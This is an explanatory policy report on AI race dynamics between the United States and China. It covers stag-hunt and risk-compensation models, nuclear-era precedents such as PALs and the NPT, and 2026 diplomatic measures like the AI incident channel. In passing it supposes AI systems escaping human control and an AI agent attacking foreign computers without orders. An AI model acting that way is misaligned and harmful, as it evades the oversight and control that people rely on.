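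### What states would have to believe about the danger

In both models, every state knows how dangerous its choices are. Real governments are much less sure, so they might learn that the race is too dangerous to win, which is more important than learning a rival's position.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence. It estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race, because 10 percent is less than 20. It could change its mind if it learned that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, or that China is less likely to develop it.

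Once they also count the risks of war and of dictatorship at home, they treat the race as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Even weak evidence that the rival will hold back would therefore be enough to justify restraint, but only to a government that accepts these payoffs.

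In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to be the better choice. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and the harm from a catastrophe at *C*. The value of losing to a safe rival depends on how much of the benefit the winner keeps, and in the harshest case the loser gets nothing.

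In that harshest case, if two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas show that both states race when *C* is below 1.6. When *C* is at least 8.9, both pause, because each would do so even if its rival raced. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause only if its rival does.

These thresholds are very sensitive to the believed risk. The first row below assumes a 15 percent risk. The other rows change only that figure and keep the same speed advantage from racing.

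| Believed risk if the racing state wins | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |

A government that believes the risk of human extinction is 1 percent might still pause if it considers extinction hundreds of times worse than losing the race. But in the example by Katzke and Futerman, the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of AI. That means *C* = 0 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and a state closely matched with its rival would race even at a 15 percent risk. The case for restraint would then depend on the dangers of war and dictatorship, which the model leaves out.

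The 15 percent figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median researcher put the risk of extinction at about 5 percent, and 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome. But the figure should be the extra risk from racing rather than pausing, which surveys about the future of AI in general don't measure.

Evidence of danger can also encourage a race. A demonstration that an AI system can defeat human control would probably also suggest that the system is powerful, which makes winning look more valuable. In the model, if the winner's advantage rises from 0.7 to its maximum of 1, the first threshold doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. Bohr's opponents had a similar reason to keep the bomb secret, because the same qualities made it frightening and useful.

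### Whether governments hold these beliefs

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the government safety institutes that followed, and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But this mostly shows that officials and the public consider the danger real, not that any government thinks it large enough to justify giving up an advantage over a rival.

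American policy since then suggests the opposite. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall, President Trump declared in September 2026 that whoever wins AI "wins" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. The same paper concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

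According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing expect very powerful AI soon, think it would let one country dominate the others, fear what a rival would do with that power, and believe the rival is already racing or soon will be. Some also accept that AI could escape human control, but think researchers need more advanced systems to learn how to prevent it. These supporters can agree with everything in a report on the danger and still want to go faster.

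Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing exposes even the winner to several largely independent dangers, including preventive war and the misuse of a system that works as intended. A government would therefore have to reject many separate arguments before it could call the race safe. This is a good reason for caution, but governments may not have accepted it.

Public statements don't always reveal what leaders believe. A president who privately fears AI might still promise to win the race in order to reassure companies or strengthen his position in negotiations. But in a stag hunt, how a rival interprets those statements also matters. If Chinese officials take American statements literally, they have less reason to expect restraint and more reason to race.

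### What rivals can see in late 2026

The easiest source of information about a rival is public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which developers and independent groups report scores. The scores allow a rough ranking of released models. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, and notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same scores and disagree about who is ahead, much as the American agencies did about Soviet missiles.

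A government institute or independent group that tests a model before its release can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. But outside testers often depend on the developer for access, and an American company has little reason to give it to a Chinese institute. Published results help a rival only as far as it trusts the testers and knows which version of the model they tested.

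Models that companies use internally but have not released are much harder to assess. Public scores show roughly what a company was willing to release, so they set only a minimum on what it can do. The gap between two countries' best internal models could be very different from the gap between their best public ones. Satellites cannot photograph a model's capabilities the way they could photograph a missile on its launcher in 1961. Rivals can therefore judge each other's products fairly well but know little about the research that would decide a race.

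This falls between private and public information in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Revealing internal models would move the race towards public information, which is safer unless a small lead gives a large advantage. Many supporters of racing believe it does, and if they are right, telling a rival exactly how close it is could make the race more dangerous.

Telling a rival about the danger does not carry quite the same risk, and two international efforts now try to provide a shared account of it. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to produce regular assessments without prescribing policy. Both could help in a stag hunt, where a government needs to know that its rival has also seen the evidence and taken it seriously. A government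 might dismiss a rival's warning as an attempt to slow it down, so a document that experts from both countries helped write is better for this purpose.

But neither body can inspect a company's internal models on its own authority, so its findings depend on what developers and researchers disclose. An honest assessment also has to report disagreement among experts. If it gave a range of 1 to 15 percent, a government that wanted to race could cite the lower figure and one that wanted to pause could cite the higher. More evidence from real failures might narrow that range, and the AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could eventually supply some of it.

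## Sharing safety methods with a rival

An incident channel lets one country tell another that something has gone wrong. A country could go further and share its methods for preventing accidents. The United States helped the Soviet Union manage its weapons in this way during some of the tensest years of the Cold War.

### Why the United States helped to lock Soviet weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is an electro-mechanical lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, which makes the weapon much harder for a rogue officer or a thief to use. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963.

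Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls PALs a security technology because they prevent unauthorised use. Safety technologies prevent accidents. One example is a sensor that can distinguish a weapon's normal flight from an abnormal event, such as a fall from a loading truck.

The United States had selfish reasons to help. If a Soviet warhead had gone off by accident during a crisis, Soviet leaders might have taken it for an American attack and retaliated. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could also have started a war that neither government wanted. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought any country with nuclear weapons should get help with PALs, and named India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples.

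A PAL does not make a warhead more powerful, and it can make the weapon slightly less useful in war because soldiers cannot fire it without the code. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, in case they lost contact with him, although he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. A rival that installs a lock only headquarters can open makes the opposite choice, giving up some readiness in exchange for control.

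Ding also describes the usual objections. Other countries might take the help as a sign that the United States approved of nuclear weapons, and build their own. A country that felt protected against accidents might keep its weapons in a more dangerous state of readiness. The government that offers help may also lose political support for assisting an enemy.

The arms race continued after the PAL exchange, and both stockpiles kept growing for years. The locks may have made each warhead less dangerous, but they gave neither side a reason to build fewer.

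### What the United States shared and what it refused

The United States was much less willing to help some other countries. Ding compares four cases.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |

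Earlier explanations focused on what the United States stood to lose, such as secrets or political support. Ding argues that the technology's complexity also matters. Early PALs were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists from both countries have to work together closely to pass it on, and each side has to trust that the other is not using the work to learn about its warheads.

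American weapons laboratories held exchanges with their Russian counterparts from 1994 to 2005 and with their Chinese counterparts from 1994 to 1999. In this period the United States shared complex safety and security technology with Russia but withheld it from China, so contact between scientists was not enough by itself to make the United States share it.

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do some other explanations. Russia already had a huge arsenal and advanced designs, so it had less to gain from a leak than China. The Soviet Union's collapse also gave American officials an unusually strong reason to worry about the security of Russian weapons. Pakistan first tested a weapon only in 1998, so helping it might have looked like a reward.

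The contrast between the Soviet Union and China is better evidence for Ding's view. The United States gave simple technology to the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, but refused complex technology to China, a weaker rival, in a calmer decade. But only one of the four cases involves simple technology, so the comparison cannot show that simple methods are always easy to share.

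### How safer technology can encourage risk

A rival that receives a safety method may respond by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues study this in a preliminary paper on races between states. They begin with the American bomb project, where Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some concern remained when the physicists went ahead with the first test in 1945.

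In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Their technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up with or overtake the leader. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy what it has. If it deploys, it chooses which version to use. A more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

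A better safety method makes any version of an AI system less likely to cause a disaster. But it also makes the powerful versions more attractive, so a state that had been holding back may decide to use one. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and it can be strong enough to raise the total risk.

As a simplified illustration, suppose a single state can deploy either a cautious version with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a powerful version that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A disaster is worth −1 to the state, and winning instead of losing is worth *e*, its enmity towards the rival. The powerful version is then worth using if it adds less than 0.2*e* to the risk of disaster. That limit is 10 percentage points when *e* is 0.5 and 20 points when *e* is 1.

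| Risk of the powerful version | What the state does at *e* = 0.5 | What the state does at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Uses the cautious version: 5% risk | Uses the cautious version: 5% risk |
| 20% | Uses the cautious version: 5% risk | Uses the powerful version: 20% risk |
| 12% | Uses the powerful version: 12% risk | Uses the powerful version: 12% risk |
| 4% | Uses the powerful version: 4% risk | Uses the powerful version: 4% risk |

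If a rival shared a method that cut the risk of the powerful version from 20 to 12 percent, a state at moderate enmity would switch to that version, raising the actual risk from 5 to 12 percent. At maximum enmity, the state would already be using the powerful version, so the actual risk would fall from 20 to 12 percent.

The full model produces the same pattern. Above a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the total risk, and that level is lower when enmity is high. A safety method is therefore more likely to help if the rivals are bitter enemies who are already taking large risks. If they are being careful, a small improvement may do harm, and only a large one is sure to help.

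### When it is dangerous for the laggard to catch up

Sharing safety methods could also help a rival that is behind catch up in capability. A safety technique may directly improve the performance of the rival's technology, or it may free up time and staff that the rival can use to make its technology more powerful.

In the Armstrong model, when capabilities are public, a smaller gap between the top two teams never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that a smaller gap can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

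A laggard that catches up raises the shared risk when enmity is only moderate, or when it was so far behind that it had little chance of winning even if it cut corners. Such a laggard does not use the risky technology while it is behind, but may start to if it catches up.

When enmity is high and the laggard is already fairly close, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. While it is still behind, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe version because the gamble gives it a real chance of winning, and the leader may take more risks in response. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can win only by taking a shortcut. Once the laggard draws level, it can hope to win without gambling.

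In the model, sharing safety methods is most likely to reduce risk between hostile rivals who are close to each other. But Ding's findings suggest that sharing complex methods requires trust, which hostile rivals are the least likely to have. Simple methods, such as the early PALs, avoid this problem.

It is hard to tell which case describes the United States and China. Chinese developers are close enough to compete, but nobody has measured how each government would feel about the other's victory. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, its enmity may be moderate, and helping it catch up could make things worse. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks the United States would lose its lead. Either way, the methods easiest to justify sharing are those that do little to make a model more capable.

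### Which AI safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to identify such methods. They describe four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader.
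- It could reveal secrets about AI or other sensitive technology.
- It could give someone an opportunity to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then assess four areas of research and conclude that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation. One is verification mechanisms, which are ways to check that a party is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work on nuclear weapons in their Joint Verification Experiment. The other is shared protocols, or agreed procedures for safety work. Part of their appeal is probably that a protocol can set out how to run a test without revealing the results.

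The dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe are greater in other kinds of work. Tests of whether a model can help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons may involve information that governments keep secret. Jointly built infrastructure could contain a backdoor. Some safety techniques also improve the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It can make a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

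Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology probably applies here too. A developer can explain a testing procedure in a document, much as American officials could explain an early PAL. But the methods for controlling a particular frontier model depend on how its developer trained it and what the engineers learned in the process. To use these methods, a rival might need access to the model and the people who built it, which would reveal much more than the safety method.

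Governments would not stop knowledge from spreading by refusing to share safety research. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

Ordinary scientific cooperation has already had large effects on capability. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved what AI systems could learn. By comparison, an agreed testing procedure seems unlikely to change the capability gap much.

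Bucknall and colleagues did not study how much each kind of cooperation would reduce the danger from AI. An area could be safe to share because it has little effect on anything. The authors all work at institutions in Europe and North America, and Chinese officials might judge the risks differently and worry, for instance, that an American verification tool contains a backdoor.

### The American and Chinese dialogue in 2026

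The US and Chinese governments had done little together on AI before 2026. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes that little further cooperation followed.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had made similar remarks. But the United States had not issued a matching statement by the time the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

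On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Chinese state media mentioned talks about AI but gave no details. On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up such a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

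A White House fact sheet also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two governments' statements differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, which is weaker than agreeing to adopt it.

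Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was one government's forecast, made before the leaders met.

The incident channel was not yet working shortly before that meeting. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

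Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports Xi's general statement that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control.

Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

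| Subject | What the governments announced | What officials and unnamed sources told the press |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it on 26 September | It was not yet working in mid-November |
| Testing practices | The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI" | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Military decisions | Chinese state media reported Xi's general call for human control of AI | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved |

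### What these measures could do

The incident channel is closer to the disclosure Bohr wanted than to sharing a safety method. It would mainly help prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent built by an American company attacked Chinese computers without anyone ordering it to, a quick explanation might keep Chinese officials from blaming the US government, provided they believed it. The two sides have not published any rules on when a government must give such an explanation.

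Exchanging testing practices resembles the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable. The risks would depend on what the officials exchanged. An outline of how to test a model before release would reveal little, but the detailed questions in a test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

China has its own reasons to take part. An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful cyber tools that China cannot obtain, leaving its networks exposed. A protocol on misuse and crisis communication would offer some protection. The analyst expects China to keep speeding up its work on AI agents while it negotiates.

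The understanding on military decisions could address a danger that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which an AI system misinterprets intelligence as evidence that an enemy is about to attack and recommends striking first. A person with time to question that recommendation might prevent a war.

However, Bessent described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

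It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is technically involved. A PAL physically prevents someone from using a weapon without the code, but this understanding depends on each military following a rule that neither government has published.

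The leaders put other commitments in writing. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China, Russia and the United States released a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The understanding on military AI may have been too new or too vague to write down. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

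Neither side has presented these measures as a way to slow AI development. Bessent said competition would continue and American companies needed to keep their lead. On 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also repeated that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Four days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, so the United States was offering to help China test its models while trying to stop it from building better ones.

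## Trading technology for restraint

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent hoped for with China would not include a promise to slow down. A technology-for-restraint bargain would require the laggard to give up the most dangerous technology in return for the technology it receives. The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

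In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) warned that the knowledge behind nuclear weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments with nuclear programmes contribute uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power. Eisenhower hoped this would begin to shrink the weapons stockpiles. He also thought the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system, which the Soviet Union had refused to accept under the Baruch Plan.

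The speech did not ask the countries receiving material to give anything up, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, attached a condition to its help. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) requires the agency to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. This still left a country free to build a bomb without the agency's help.

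The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closed that gap for the countries that joined it. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the two groups different duties.

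| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| II | No duty under this article, though Article I forbids them to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries get them | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| IV | Must help the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in the exchange |
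| VI | Must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, and on disarmament | Have the same duty |

The non-nuclear states also accept IAEA inspections. Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The two superpowers offered technology only after other countries objected to their first draft of the treaty. Stafford and Trager (2022) recount in *The IAEA Solution* that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would simply stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building one within a decade. The superpowers started revising the draft in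 the second half of 1967 and added guarantees on peaceful technology, and the General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

Some historians doubt that this was a trade. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the non-nuclear states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of civil technology. Both claims could be true. Article IV does not specify how much technology anyone must provide, so a government could sign the treaty without planning to provide much.

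### How a leader could pay a laggard in technology

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager base their model of an AI race between two states on the treaty. Their results are provisional, because the paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022. The research organisation that published it, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), shows no later version on its page for the paper.

In the model, two states each have a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader has more than the laggard. In each period, both choose whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

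Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps its newest discoveries and shares nothing in the period when it reaches transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both states race from then on.

The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both also benefit from fewer accidents, since only the leader tries out new discoveries, and it tests them before sharing them. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that catches up may start to use risky technology. This trade avoids that problem because the laggard has agreed not to try anything new.

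No court or international body has to enforce the deal. Each state keeps to it only if it prefers the deal to a race, and that preference depends on how far apart the states are.

### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate this with the following values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of receiving 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
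| θ | Chance that the next discovery beyond the leader's level is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected harm to each state from one state's research in one period (the cost of an accident, λ, times its probability, φ) | 0.25 |
| α | Value per period of a discovery that only one state has; if both have it, each gets half | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period after transformative AI | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period after transformative AI | 4 |

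Research itself costs 1 per period.

Consider the laggard under the deal. In each period, the leader has a 36 percent chance of making an ordinary discovery (0.4 × 0.9) and a 4 percent chance of reaching transformative AI (0.4 × 0.1). After an ordinary discovery, the laggard receives an older one that gives it 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55 today. Losing the race costs it 4 in every later period, or 76 today. Its expected payoff per period, after subtracting the harm from the leader's accidents, is

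0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 − 0.25 = −0.212.

The deal survives each period with probability 0.96, so the laggard's total is −0.212/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The laggard therefore expects to be worse off under the deal than if AI development stopped, and it accepts only if a race would be even worse.

The leader is most tempted to cheat just after making a discovery. If it keeps the discovery to itself, it gains 17.1, twice the 8.55 it gets by sharing. But it also gives up the rest of the deal, which is worth another 35.3, and has to race instead. The totals below come from solving the model for each gap and leave out the value of what each state already knows.

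| Gap in discoveries | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader cheats and races | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader breaks the deal |

The leader and the laggard both cooperate only when the gap between them is 2, a result Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

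At a gap of 2, the leader has only a weak reason to cooperate, since sharing is worth less than 2 percent more than cheating. If the expected harm from accidents falls from 0.25 to 0.15 in the same calculation, the deal fails at every gap, because a leader that is less worried about its rival's accidents has less reason to share technology to prevent them.

Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share its technology. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal however far behind it is, but the leader never shares because it has too little to fear from losing. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, caring more about winning never makes the race safer. The results differ because states in the sharing model can respond to each other over time, so the leader's fear of losing gives it a reason to keep a promise.

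The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries (α). If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without getting anything in return. If it is very high, neither side will hold back, and a deal is impossible whatever the gap between them.

We can't tell from this whether the United States and China are the right distance apart. A discovery takes 2.5 periods on average in the example, so a gap of 2 is five periods of work. If a period is a year, the laggard would be five years behind, much further than most people think China is. But Stafford and Trager did not fit their numbers to real data, and other values would move the range.

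### Why sharing can work where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. A single large payment won't work without an enforcer, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Regular payments have a different problem. While the laggard does no research, the leader keeps moving ahead. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even if the payments ended, so the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before that point. But the leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so neither side agrees to the deal.

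Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard can still threaten to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to share. In the model, this advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

Stafford and Trager also find cases where only cash works, and others where either method works. Cash has a practical advantage because the laggard becomes less dangerous over time. Under a sharing deal, the laggard stays close enough to race again if its government changes or the two countries quarrel over something else.

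Stafford and Trager also consider cheating that the other side cannot see. If the laggard can do research in secret, the deal sometimes fails, because the laggard gets a chance of winning while still receiving technology from the leader. But the laggard may have no reason to cheat, even undetected, when transformative AI is many periods away or when accidents are likely, since an accident would also expose the secret research.

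If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that it will share one older discovery on fixed dates. However, a leader that loses its lead through bad luck will have nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. In each version of the model, only one side can hide its actions, but real governments would have to worry about both kinds of cheating at once.

The model also leaves out war and sabotage. A laggard that has promised to let its rival win might attack when the rival gets close, especially if it expects defeat to be permanent. The leader cannot earn the laggard's trust by promising to treat it well after winning, because the model ends when one side wins.

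### Whether the nuclear bargain stopped the bomb from spreading

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries could build them. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason so few have done so, and that the offer of civil nuclear technology helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without the bomb.

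The comparison with Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence, because it may have been wrong whatever governments did. Many countries that could have built a bomb were also US allies that relied on American weapons for protection. Ukraine received security assurances as well as civil nuclear help when it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, so its decision doesn't show what technology alone can achieve.

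Membership is also voluntary. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and carried out its first nuclear test three years later. The treaty may have restrained its members, but the countries most determined to have nuclear weapons could stay out or leave.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, was the clearest warning about civil assistance. India used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India did not break the treaty, since it was not a member, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. That description was less strange then than it sounds now, because Article V of the treaty promises non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, though other countries would have to carry them out.

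In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyzed more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, and concluded that civil nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, increases this risk. The danger is greatest when the recipient also faces a threat to its security.

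Stafford and Trager cite two other studies that point in the same direction. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical help from the IAEA. Matthew Kroenig studied what he calls sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium, so his findings are less relevant to ordinary civil aid.

But Fuhrmann also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. The bargain gives a country technology that makes a bomb easier to build in return for a promise not to build one. The technology could make a weapons programme more likely, and the promise could make it less likely. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the promise's effect has been important. After India's test, most major suppliers helped only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements, and she finds that the prospect of civil technology persuaded some countries to join.

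The agreements Fuhrmann studied go back to 1950, eighteen years before the treaty, and many suppliers set weaker conditions before 1974, so his data include much technology that countries received without promising to give up nuclear weapons. A country that already wanted a bomb also had a reason to ask for reactors, which could account for some of the connection he found. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that researchers still disagree about whether the system around the IAEA has done more harm than good. The evidence does suggest that giving away technology without conditions is dangerous, even when the technology looks peaceful.

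### The complaint about disarmament

Non-nuclear states also expected the countries with nuclear weapons to work towards giving them up, but Article VI requires only negotiations and sets no deadline. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for 18 years after the treaty.

Members review the treaty about every five years. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Negotiators had already greatly weakened the draft. They took out a direct call for the United States and Russia to start negotiating a replacement for New START, as well as any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula.

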